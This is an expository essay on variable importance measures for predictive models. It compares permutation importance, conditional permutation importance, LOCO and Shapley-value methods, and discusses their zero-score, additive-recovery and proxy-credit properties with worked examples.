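# Desirable properties of variable importance measures: additive recovery, zero scores for absent predictors, and main versus total effects

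## What an importance measure takes in and what it reports

A variable importance measure takes a predictive model and a data set and returns one number for each input variable, summarizing how much that variable matters. These measures exist because accurate models are usually hard to interpret. A person can read the five coefficients of a small linear regression, but not the hundreds of decision trees whose predictions a random forest averages. A biologist with thousands of genetic markers can use importance scores to decide which ones to study next, and an auditor can use them to check whether a tool for predicting reoffending relies on race.

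Different measures often give different answers. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a data scientist with 731 daily records of bike rentals and 12 predictors. A random forest explains 90% of the variance in held-out data. Two standard measures share four of their top six predictors (temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011) but rank those four in different orders. The data scientist has no obvious way to tell which order to believe, and real practitioners seem to be in no better position. In a study by Krishna and colleagues, cited in the guide, people from industry and science chose among explanation methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already thought.

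A better way to choose a measure is to list the properties a score should have and check which measures have them. Stating those properties requires some definitions.

### Predictors, outcome and fitted function

Let $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$ be the predictors, or input variables, and let $Y$ be the outcome. Training on a sample of cases produces the fitted function $f$, which turns predictor values $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$. When the outcome is a number, $f(x)$ approximates $E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among all cases with those predictor values. Statisticians call this average, as a function of $x$, the population regression. When the outcome is a category, $f(x)$ usually approximates the probability of one class. $X_{-j}$ stands for all the predictors except $X_j$.

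Scores can be local or global. A local score concerns one case, and can show which variables best explain why the algorithm advised against a loan to a particular applicant. A global score concerns the whole distribution of the data, and "importance score" without qualification means a global score. A predictor can determine a few predictions and still have a small global score, because most cases fall outside the region where it matters.

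A second distinction, which causes more trouble, is between explaining the fitted function $f$ and using $f$ as a stand-in to learn about the population regression. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, call the first algorithmic importance and the second statistical importance. The two can easily differ. Ewald and colleagues simulated an outcome unrelated to $X_1$ or $X_2$, where $X_2$ is a nearly exact copy of $X_1$, and fitted a linear model with interactions to 7,000 cases. The fitted function contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are nearly equal in the data, the two parts almost cancel and the term barely harms the predictions. Still, $f$ uses both predictors even though the population regression depends on neither.

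Explaining $f$ is the easier of the two jobs. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that anyone can evaluate $f$ at any $x$, whereas learning about $E[Y \mid X = x]$ ordinarily requires gathering data. It is also hard to get from one to the other because many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different predictors. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore report the lowest and highest reliance on a predictor among all the models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, split a score's total error, as an estimate of population importance, into model error and estimation error. Model error is the gap between importance in the population and importance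 according to the fitted model. Estimation error comes from evaluating the fitted model's importance on a finite sample.

Neither kind of importance is causal. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, reserve the term causal importance for counterfactual claims, such as how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, borrow an example about scurvy. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption makes citrus look like the cure, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. The importance score for citrus could describe that regression accurately and still mislead someone choosing a treatment.

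Zhu and Apley aim to interpret a given $f$, good or bad. They treat it as a fixed function, so the only source of randomness in an expression like $\text{Var}[f(X)]$ is $X$. If $f$ is a poor model, they regard that as a problem with $f$ and not with the importance measure.

### Permutation importance

The natural way to find out whether a model needs a predictor is to remove the predictor and see what changes. A fitted function can't run with an input missing, so this requires either substituting other values for the predictor or training a new model without it. The main importance measures differ mostly in how they handle the missing input.

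Permutation importance fills the gap with values from other cases. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and the model-agnostic version works for any $f$. First compute the average loss of the model on a table of data, where the loss $L(y, \hat y)$ is a penalty for predicting $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$, for instance the squared error $(y - \hat y)^2$. Then shuffle the column for $X_j$, leave the outcomes and all the other columns alone, run $f$ on the altered rows and compute the average loss again. The score is the increase. In the notation of expectations,

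$$\text{PI}_j = E\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ has the same distribution as $X_j$ but is independent of both $X_{-j}$ and $Y$. So the score compares the error of one and the same function in two situations: with the true value of $X_j$, and with a value that carries no information about the case at hand.

In the original version of permutation importance for classification, as formalised in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008), each tree's score is the drop in the share of correct classifications when $X_j$ is permuted among the cases that the tree did not train on. The forest's score is the average over trees. Fisher and colleagues instead permute the inputs to the whole model rather than to each tree, and they average over all pairs of different cases where Breiman used a single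 random shuffle. They also prefer a ratio of losses to a difference. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling $X_j$ doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on $X_j$.

### Marginal sampling, conditional sampling and extrapolation

Shuffling a column is a form of marginal sampling, because it draws the replacement for $X_j$ from the overall distribution of $X_j$, regardless of the other predictors' values. Conditional sampling draws the replacement from the distribution of $X_j$ given the values of the other predictors in the same row. The two methods are equivalent when the predictors are independent, but can differ greatly when they are correlated.

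Zhu and Apley plot an example with two standard normal predictors (mean 0, variance 1) that have correlation 0.9. In a row with $x_2 = 2$, marginal sampling replaces $x_1$ by a standard normal draw, and 95% of such draws lie between $-1.96$ and $1.96$. Conditional sampling draws from the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2 = x_2$, which is normal with mean $0.9x_2$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. For this row, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so 95% of the draws lie between 0.95 and 2.65. Marginal sampling can therefore produce values, such as $-1$, that are not typical when $x_2 = 2$.

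In the real data, the two predictors stay close together. The variance of $X_1 - X_2$ is $2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2$, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. Shuffling the whole column makes the predictors independent, which raises the variance of the difference to 2 and its standard deviation to 1.41. In about a third of the shuffled points, the predictors differ by more than three of the original standard deviations, compared with roughly one real point in 370. About 5% of the shuffled points have one predictor above 1 and the other below $-1$, compared with fewer than one real point in 100,000.

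Evaluating $f$ at predictor combinations far from any training data is extrapolation, and training barely constrains $f$ there. A learning algorithm reduces the loss on the training cases, so two models can agree wherever there are data and differ greatly elsewhere. Permutation importance would then give them different scores, even though they perform the same on real cases.

With real variables, the new rows can be absurd as well as rare. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that if a model includes both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes the analyst evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Mase and colleagues list other examples: people who graduated from high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood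 pressure is below their diastolic. How badly a model behaves on such inputs is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the kind of model.

### Conditional permutation importance

Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula as permutation importance but draws the replacement $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$, independently of $Y$ once $X_{-j}$ is known. The score compares the error of $f$ when it uses the true value of $X_j$ with its error when it uses a different value that would have fitted the rest of the row just as well.

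Strobl and colleagues, who proposed the idea for random forests, motivate it with a study of hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, because hospitals that take on many serious cases have more complications and more deaths. The association disappears among patients with similar severity of illness, so it doesn't show that the complications cause the deaths. Once a model includes severity, the complication rate adds little or nothing to the prediction, and Strobl and colleagues wanted a score that reflects this.

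In practice the conditional distribution is unknown, so the analyst has to approximate it. One option is to shuffle $X_j$ only within groups of rows that have similar values of the correlated predictors. Strobl and colleagues take the group boundaries from the splits in the trees. Zhu and Apley observe that when there are many correlated predictors, the groups have to be wide, which reintroduces some of the extrapolation. Another option, described by Du and colleagues, is to regress $X_j$ on the other predictors and add to the fitted value a residual from another randomly chosen row. With the two normal predictors above, the replacement for $x_1$ would be $0.9x_2$ plus a residual with variance 0.19, which matches the conditional distribution exactly. The method needs the residual to be independent of the other predictors, which holds for jointly normal data but is a restrictive assumption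 elsewhere.

### Leave-one-covariate-out

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, changes the model and leaves the data as they are. Lei and colleagues proposed it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). Delete the column for $X_j$, run the same training procedure on what remains to get a second function $f_{-j}$, and compare the two on new cases:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = E\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

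The second model is trained without $X_j$, so it can compensate by using predictors correlated with $X_j$. LOCO thus compares the best the training procedure can do with $X_j$ to the best it can do without it. Fisher and colleagues note that because LOCO involves two models, it does not measure how much either one relies on $X_j$. They call it algorithm reliance because the two fits share only the training algorithm.

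Verdinelli and Wasserman define LOCO for the population regression, with no fitted model at all. Write $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ and $\mu_{-j}(x_{-j}) = E[Y \mid X_{-j} = x_{-j}]$. Under squared error,

$$\text{LOCO}_j = E\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big] = E\big[\text{Var}[\mu(X) \mid X_{-j}]\big],$$

which is also the variance of $Y$ times the drop in $R^2$, the share of variance explained, when $X_j$ leaves the regression. (The last expression is one of the Sobol' indices, a family of scores from the analysis of computer simulations.)

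If $f$ equals $\mu$ and the loss is squared error, the conditional permutation score is exactly twice LOCO. This is because, given $X_{-j}$, the true value of $X_j$ and its replacement are independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Du and colleagues include a factor of $\tfrac12$ in their definition of conditional permutation importance, which makes the two scores equal. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

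### Shapley values

Permutation importance, its conditional variant and LOCO all remove one predictor while the rest stay available. The Shapley value also looks at what $X_j$ contributes when some or all of the others are missing. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In the application to models the predictors are the players, and a value function $v(S)$ specifies what a subset $S$ of them can achieve. The Shapley value of $X_j$ is

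$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With these weights, $\phi_j$ is the average increase in $v$ when $X_j$ enters, if the predictors enter one at a time in a random order. With two predictors there are two orders, and $\phi_1 = \tfrac12[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]$.

Everything then turns on the choice of $v$. For a single case $x$, the obvious candidate is the prediction that $f$ makes from the predictors in $S$ alone. Since $f$ needs all its inputs, one has to average over the missing ones, and the choice between marginal and conditional sampling returns:

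$$v^{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big], \qquad v^{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{-S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{-S}$ the missing predictors. For example, let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, with the two normal predictors from before. At $x = (1, 0.5)$, the prediction is 1.5. The average prediction is 0, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$ either way.

- With the marginal value function, $v(\{1\}) = 1$ and $v(\{2\}) = 0.5$, because the missing predictor averages 0. The Shapley values are $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0.5$.
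- With the conditional value function, $X_1 = 1$ makes the expected value of $X_2$ equal to 0.9, so $v(\{1\}) = 1.9$. In the same way $v(\{2\}) = 0.95$. The Shapley values are $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1.9) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 0.95) = 1.225$ and $\phi_2 = 0.275$.

Both pairs add up to 1.5, but they divide it differently because the conditional version also credits each predictor with what its value implies about the other.

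These values are local, and they can be combined into a global score in more than one way. A plain average over cases lets positive and negative contributions cancel, so it is common to average the absolute values or the squares. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, build a global score directly. In their method, SAGE, $v(S)$ is the reduction in expected loss when the model predicts from $S$ rather than from no predictors, and $f$ stays fixed. They define the predictions from $S$ by conditional sampling, but their algorithm samples marginally for convenience. They acknowledge that this shifts the meaning of the scores from the information in each predictor towards the mechanism of the model.

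### Properties in place of a ground truth

Predictions can be checked against the actual outcome, but there are no known importances against which to check an importance measure. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Hama, Mase and Owen as saying that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only several definitions with different tradeoffs. Mase and colleagues give the example of a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes. If one issue cost her 11,000 votes, it seems fair to blame that issue. If nine other issues also cost her more than 10,000 votes each, it is much less clear that the first is the reason she lost.

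Knowing the entire distribution of the data does not settle which definition of importance to use either, as an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen shows. Let $Z$ and $W$ be independent standard normal predictors, let $Q$ be a third standard normal predictor, correlated with $Z$ at $\rho$ and independent of $W$, and let $Y = ZW$ plus noise. If importance means how much a predictor reduces squared error on its own, all three score zero, since none predicts $Y$ alone. If it means how much a predictor adds to the other two, the scores are $1 - \rho^2$ for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for $Q$. Both sets of scores are correct under their own definitions. A simulation can show whether a method recovers a chosen target, but people disagree about which target to choose.

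Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, call importance "inherently subjective" but still propose a minimal requirement for every measure. Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms. Researchers in the field usually state what a score should do in cases where the answer seems clear, then test the measures against that. These properties are also open to dispute, but they are precise enough to check on functions with one-line formulas.

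Zhu and Apley list seven properties, and grant that some are debatable. Three of them concern the value of the score:

- **Zero importance for absent predictors.** If changing $x_j$ never changes $f(x)$ while the other predictors stay fixed, the score of $X_j$ should be zero.
- **Additive recovery.** If $f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(x_{-j})$, so that $X_j$ enters only through a term of its own, its score should depend only on that term, for example as $\text{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$.
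- **Comparable main and total effects.** There should be one score for the average effect of $X_j$ and another that also includes its interactions with other predictors, and the second should never be smaller than the first and should equal it only when $f$ is additive in $X_j$.

The other four concern how an analyst computes the score. The measure should require a reasonable amount of computation, even for large data sets and complex models. It should be reliable when predictors are correlated, without requiring extrapolation. It should need only $f$ and the training data, with no surrogate model to imitate $f$ and no refitting with predictors left out or shuffled. Finally, it should not require a model of the joint distribution of the predictors, or of one predictor given the others, since these are unknown in practice and hard to estimate when there are many predictors.

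## Zero importance for predictors the function does not use

Formally, a predictor $X_j$ is absent from $f$ if

$$f(x_j, x_{-j}) = f(x_j', x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x_j,\ x_j' \text{ and } x_{-j}.$$

Absent predictors are common in practice. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero) to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model kept body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement, and gave the other seven predictors coefficients of zero.

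Zhu and Apley ask for the one-way form of the property, in which an absent predictor must score zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman adopt the two-way form as their functional dependence axiom, which requires the score of $X_j$ to be zero if and only if $\mu(x)$ is not a function of $x_j$. Here $\mu$ is the population regression, not a fitted model.

The one-way form is a weak requirement, since a measure that scored every predictor zero would meet it. But some of the most popular measures fail it. The two-way form matters most to someone who plans to discard predictors with low scores.

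### The proxy example

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation $\rho$, let $f(x) = x_1$, and let the outcome be $X_1$ plus independent noise. The function $f$ does not use $X_2$, but $X_2$ is a proxy for $X_1$ because the two are correlated.

Permutation importance and conditional permutation importance both give $X_2$ a score of exactly zero, because shuffling its column leaves every prediction unchanged. LOCO also gives zero, because a model refitted without $X_2$ still has $X_1$ and predicts just as well.

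Shapley values also count what $X_2$ contributes when $X_1$ is missing. Let the value of a set of predictors be the variance of the output that they explain, $V(S) = \text{Var}\big[E[f(X) \mid X_S]\big]$. The Shapley values of this game are known as Shapley effects, and they add up to the variance of $f(X)$, which is 1 here. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, work through this case. On its own, $X_2$ predicts the output by $E[X_1 \mid X_2] = \rho X_2$, which has variance $\rho^2$. So $V(\varnothing) = 0$, $V(\{1\}) = 1$, $V(\{2\}) = \rho^2$ and $V(\{1,2\}) = 1$, and

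$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(\rho^2 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \frac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - \rho^2) = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, $X_2$ gets 0.405, or about two fifths of the variance of a function that ignores it.

Another common global score averages the squared conditional Shapley values over all cases. The local value of $X_2$ is $\tfrac12(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = \rho x_2/2$, and its mean square is $\rho^2/4$, or 0.2025 at $\rho = 0.9$. The local value of $X_1$ is $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$, with mean square $1 - 3\rho^2/4$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, both scores approach $\tfrac14$ and don't show which predictor $f$ uses. With marginal sampling, knowing $X_2$ alone leaves the expected output at zero, so the local value of $X_2$ is zero in every case.

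| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_1$ at $\rho = 0.9$ | $X_2$ at $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (squared error) | $2$ | $0$ | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | $2(1-\rho^2)$ | $0$ | 0.38 | 0 |
| LOCO | $1-\rho^2$ | $0$ | 0.19 | 0 |
| Mean squared Shapley value, marginal | $1$ | $0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared Shapley value, conditional | $1-3\rho^2/4$ | $\rho^2/4$ | 0.3925 | 0.2025 |
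| Shapley share of the variance | $1-\rho^2/2$ | $\rho^2/2$ | 0.595 | 0.405 |

One repair is to find the absent predictors first, set their scores to zero and compute Shapley effects for the rest. Huang and Joseph proposed such a method in 2025, but Cho and Joseph point out that a weak predictor can pass the screening and still receive a large score. In their example, $y = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is 0.9, and $x_2$ is independent of both. The Shapley effect of $x_3$ is 0.2028, a fifth of the total, although $x_3$ has almost no influence on the output. Changing the rule for dividing the variance works better, and one such rule, proportional marginal effects, gives an absent proxy a score of zero.

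Estimating the conditional expectations from data can add a further distortion. If no value of any predictor occurs twice in the training data, as is typical of precise measurements, only one row matches the case in question on any given predictor. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the first predictor to enter then gets the entire difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the later ones get nothing. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every predictor the same local value, whatever $f$ is. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would give all ten predictors identical values. Analysts can avoid this by also counting rows that nearly match, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

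### Shapley's dummy axiom

These results are consistent with the dummy axiom, one of the axioms that define the Shapley value. The axiom requires that a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing: if $v(S \cup \{j\}) = v(S)$ for every set $S$, then $\phi_j = 0$. It applies to the value function $v$, not to $f$. In the proxy example, $V(\{2\}) - V(\varnothing) = \rho^2$ because $X_2$ by itself predicts the output. So $X_2$ is not a dummy in the game, even though it is absent from $f$.

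Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain the confusion with an even simpler case. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two binary variables that are always equal, each value having probability $\tfrac12$, and let $f(x) = x_1$. At $x = (1, 1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is $\tfrac12$, so there is $\tfrac12$ to divide between the predictors. With conditional sampling, learning either $X_1 = 1$ or $X_2 = 1$ raises the expected output to 1, so each predictor gets $\tfrac14$. With marginal sampling, learning $X_2$ leaves the expected output at $\tfrac12$, so $X_1$ gets the full $\tfrac12$ and $X_2$ gets zero.

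In this example, $f$ takes the values of the two predictors, while the value function takes two yes-or-no indicators of whether each predictor is known. With conditional sampling, the value function depends on the second indicator even though $f$ does not depend on the second predictor. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the axiom holds for the wrong function, the value function rather than $f$.

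Sundararajan and Najmi agree, and restate the dummy axiom for $f$: a predictor that is absent from $f$ must get zero. If $v$ uses marginal sampling, the original axiom implies the restated one. When $f$ ignores $x_j$, the average $E[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$ stays the same after $j$ joins $S$, so $j$ is a dummy in the game. If $v$ uses conditional sampling, the implication fails, because adding $j$ to $S$ can change the distribution of the missing predictors. People often justify Shapley values by the theorem that only one allocation satisfies the axioms for a given $v$. That theorem does not determine which $v$ to use.

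One can also keep the original axiom and accept its stricter idea of a null predictor. Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023), in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, do this with a value function that measures how much the distribution of $Y$ changes once the predictors in $S$ are known. They prove that the resulting Shapley value is zero if and only if the predictor adds nothing to any subset of the others. Few predictors meet this condition, and being independent of $Y$ isn't enough. If $Y$ equals 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1, neither bit alone is informative about $Y$, but together they determine it, so it seems right that each scores $\tfrac12$. However, a proxy also fails to qualify as null, because it helps whenever the predictor it stands in for is missing from the subset.

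*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that requires a zero only when neither $f$ nor the joint density of the data changes with the predictor. This guarantee is very limited. In the proxy example, it would not cover $X_2$ even at $\rho = 0$, when $X_2$ is pure noise, because a normal variable's density changes with its value.

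### Absence from the regression and conditional independence

Under the functional dependence axiom, a predictor is null when the average outcome $\mu(x)$ does not depend on it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues define null predictors differently in their minimal axiom, which requires the score of $X_j$ to be zero if and only if $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given the other predictors, written $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$. Under this independence, $X_j$ adds no information about $Y$, including how much $Y$ varies, once the other predictors are known.

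Conditional independence always implies absence from $\mu$, because if the distribution of $Y$ does not change with $x_j$, neither does its mean. The converse holds if $Y = \mu(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $X$. Given $X = x$, the outcome then has the distribution of $\varepsilon$ shifted by $\mu(x)$, so if $\mu$ does not depend on $x_j$, neither does the distribution. The two definitions therefore pick out the same predictors under additive noise. They also do so for an outcome with two classes, because the probability of one class determines the whole distribution.

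Without additive noise, the functional dependence axiom and the minimal axiom can disagree. Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeat a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and $Y$ is normal with mean $X_1$ and variance $X_2$. The population regression is $\mu(x) = x_1$, so the functional dependence axiom requires a zero score for $X_2$. But $X_2$ strongly affects how far off a prediction might be. When $X_1 = 0$, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 of zero if $X_2 = 1$, and within 3.92 if $X_2 = 4$. The minimal axiom therefore requires a positive score for $X_2$.

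LOCO with squared error gives $X_2$ a score of zero here because squared error measures only how well the mean is predicted. A loss that evaluates the entire predicted distribution would give it a positive score. The better score depends on whether the user cares only about averages or also about uncertainty. An insurer, for example, would surely care about both.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prefer conditional independence partly because many tests for it already exist, with guarantees about the rate of false discoveries. They know of no test designed for functional dependence. Where the two coincide, an analyst can use the existing tests for either.

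Permutation importance, conditional permutation importance, LOCO and marginal SAGE all satisfy the minimal axiom under additive noise, but conditional SAGE does not. The result for permutation importance is perhaps surprising, because Ewald and colleagues had associated it with marginal independence, meaning independence from $Y$ without conditioning on anything else. Reyero Lobo and colleagues answer that the population regression already leaves out any predictor that is conditionally independent of $Y$, so shuffling that predictor can't change the regression's predictions.

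Their argument requires $f$ to equal $\mu$. A fitted function can use a predictor that is useless in the population, like the two predictors in the spurious term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat a positive score for such a predictor as an estimation error, and assume that it vanishes as the sample grows. Zhu and Apley want to explain the fitted $f$, so for them a positive score would be correct, since $f$ does use the predictor. For the same model and data, the predictor should therefore score zero under the statistical reading of the zero property but not under the functional one.

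### Should proxies get credit?

Both axioms imply a score of zero for $X_2$ in the proxy example, but some researchers think a positive score is desirable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the indirect influence debate. Adler and colleagues want a score to reveal influence that reaches the output through other predictors, while Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit an input that cannot change the output.

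For Shapley values, the debate is mostly about conditional and marginal sampling. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the two camps: Janzing and colleagues recommend marginal sampling for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional sampling for risk management, because marginal sampling evaluates the model at combinations that never occur. There is not even agreement on which practice is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional Shapley values as standard, whereas Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, say that the marginal kind is more widely used. (SHAP is the name under which Lundberg and Lee popularized Shapley values for explaining predictions.)

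**Hidden reliance on a sensitive attribute.** Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, worry about a model that has no gender input but can reconstruct gender from the other inputs. If gender is an exact function $\tilde\Psi$ of the other inputs, replacing gender with $\tilde\Psi$ throughout a model that uses it produces a new model that does not use gender but makes the same decision about every real person. The marginal Shapley value of gender is zero in the new model, while the conditional value does not change.

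Frye and colleagues tested a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional scores stayed roughly the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index still had a nonzero conditional Shapley value because it is correlated with the predictors in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same calculation could expose reliance on a sensitive variable that someone deliberately excluded.

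A model could rely on an attribute through a proxy, but a positive conditional score is poor evidence that it does. In the proxy example, $X_2$ scores $\rho^2/4$ whether $X_1$ is a legitimate predictor that happens to be correlated with sex or a stand-in that the modeler chose in order to discriminate. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the opposite mistake. When a model complies with a rule against using some attribute, an auditor who sees a large conditional score for that attribute may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. To check whether a model treats groups differently, it seems better to compare its predictions across the groups, and Chen and colleagues themselves mention that a plain correlation analysis can identify surrogate variables.

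A biologist may want to find the genes that affect a drug response rather than explain one particular fitted model. Chen and colleagues took the expression levels of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 levels plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, using both conditional and marginal versions. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and a dropped gene may be the real cause. Conditional Shapley values can credit the dropped genes, which gives them a chance to be tested.

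This is the best case I know of for crediting a predictor the model ignores, and the same experiment also contains a good reply.

Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a related regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors. Marginal Shapley values could then reflect the correlated genes as well. A biologist who wants correlated genes on the list can therefore choose a different model and keep a score that is faithful to it.

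Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional value of a set $S$ is the true probability of the class given $X_S$. The scores then describe how well each predictor forecasts the outcome, alone and in combination, and do not depend on the fitted model. To check this, they predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs, and retrained a random forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of questions. The Shapley values from retraining agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

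Frye and colleagues also show that marginal sampling can produce serious errors. They generated outliers in which 5 of 20 predictors broke the usual pattern, and trained a detector that identified the outliers perfectly. Marginal Shapley values failed to rank those five predictors highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values made far fewer errors. These results are a good reason to distrust marginal sampling, but they don't justify giving proxies nonzero scores, because LOCO and conditional permutation importance also avoid the impossible combinations and still give proxies a score of zero.

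**Indirect causes.** Suppose the regression in the scurvy example includes both citrus consumption and vitamin C intake. Citrus affects scurvy only through vitamin C, so the population regression does not depend on it, and it should score zero under either axiom. But giving sailors fresh citrus prevents scurvy, which someone looking for a treatment would want to know.

However, data of this kind can't distinguish an indirect cause from a correlate. The citrus case has the structure $X \to Z \to Y$, where $Z$ is vitamin C. In the hospital example, severity of illness ($Z$) causes both complications ($X$) and deaths ($Y$), so the structure is $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$. In both cases, $X$ is correlated with $Y$ but independent of it given $Z$. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, cite an argument by Grömping that a measure meant for causal explanation must therefore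 give $X$ a positive score in both cases. They turn this into a "blood relation" axiom: a predictor should have a positive score if and only if a causal path connects it to $Y$ in either direction or the two share a common cause.

Janssen and colleagues' own measure removes from the other predictors everything that depends on $X_j$, then scores $X_j$ by how much it adds. In the proxy example, removing the dependence on $X_2$ turns $X_1$ into $X_1 - \rho X_2$, which explains $1 - \rho^2$ of the variance. Adding $X_2$ raises this to 1, so under squared error $X_2$ scores $\rho^2$, or 0.81 at $\rho = 0.9$, which is twice its Shapley share. They prove that the measure satisfies their axiom when the data are jointly normal and contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies.

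A score like this can help a scientist avoid overlooking an indirect cause, but it also assigns importance to surgical complications, just as it does to citrus. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value means only that the predictor and the outcome are associated. Zhu and Apley accept that their zero property need not hold in causal inference. They want to measure direct effects on $f$, and suggest that follow-up studies could then look for the causes of the predictors with large direct effects.

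Janzing and colleagues use causal reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion from Janssen and colleagues. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The entered numbers are the only causes of the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations among the attributes. Setting one of these numbers leaves the others with their usual distribution, which is marginal sampling. On this view, an absent predictor has no effect to measure, because entering a different number for it does not change the output.

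Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with a logistic regression trained to predict loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, because following the conditional ranking meant changing some features the model hardly used. This outcome was close to guaranteed, since the log odds in a logistic regression are linear, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its average. The experiment shows a use for marginal values, but it could hardly have favored conditional ones.

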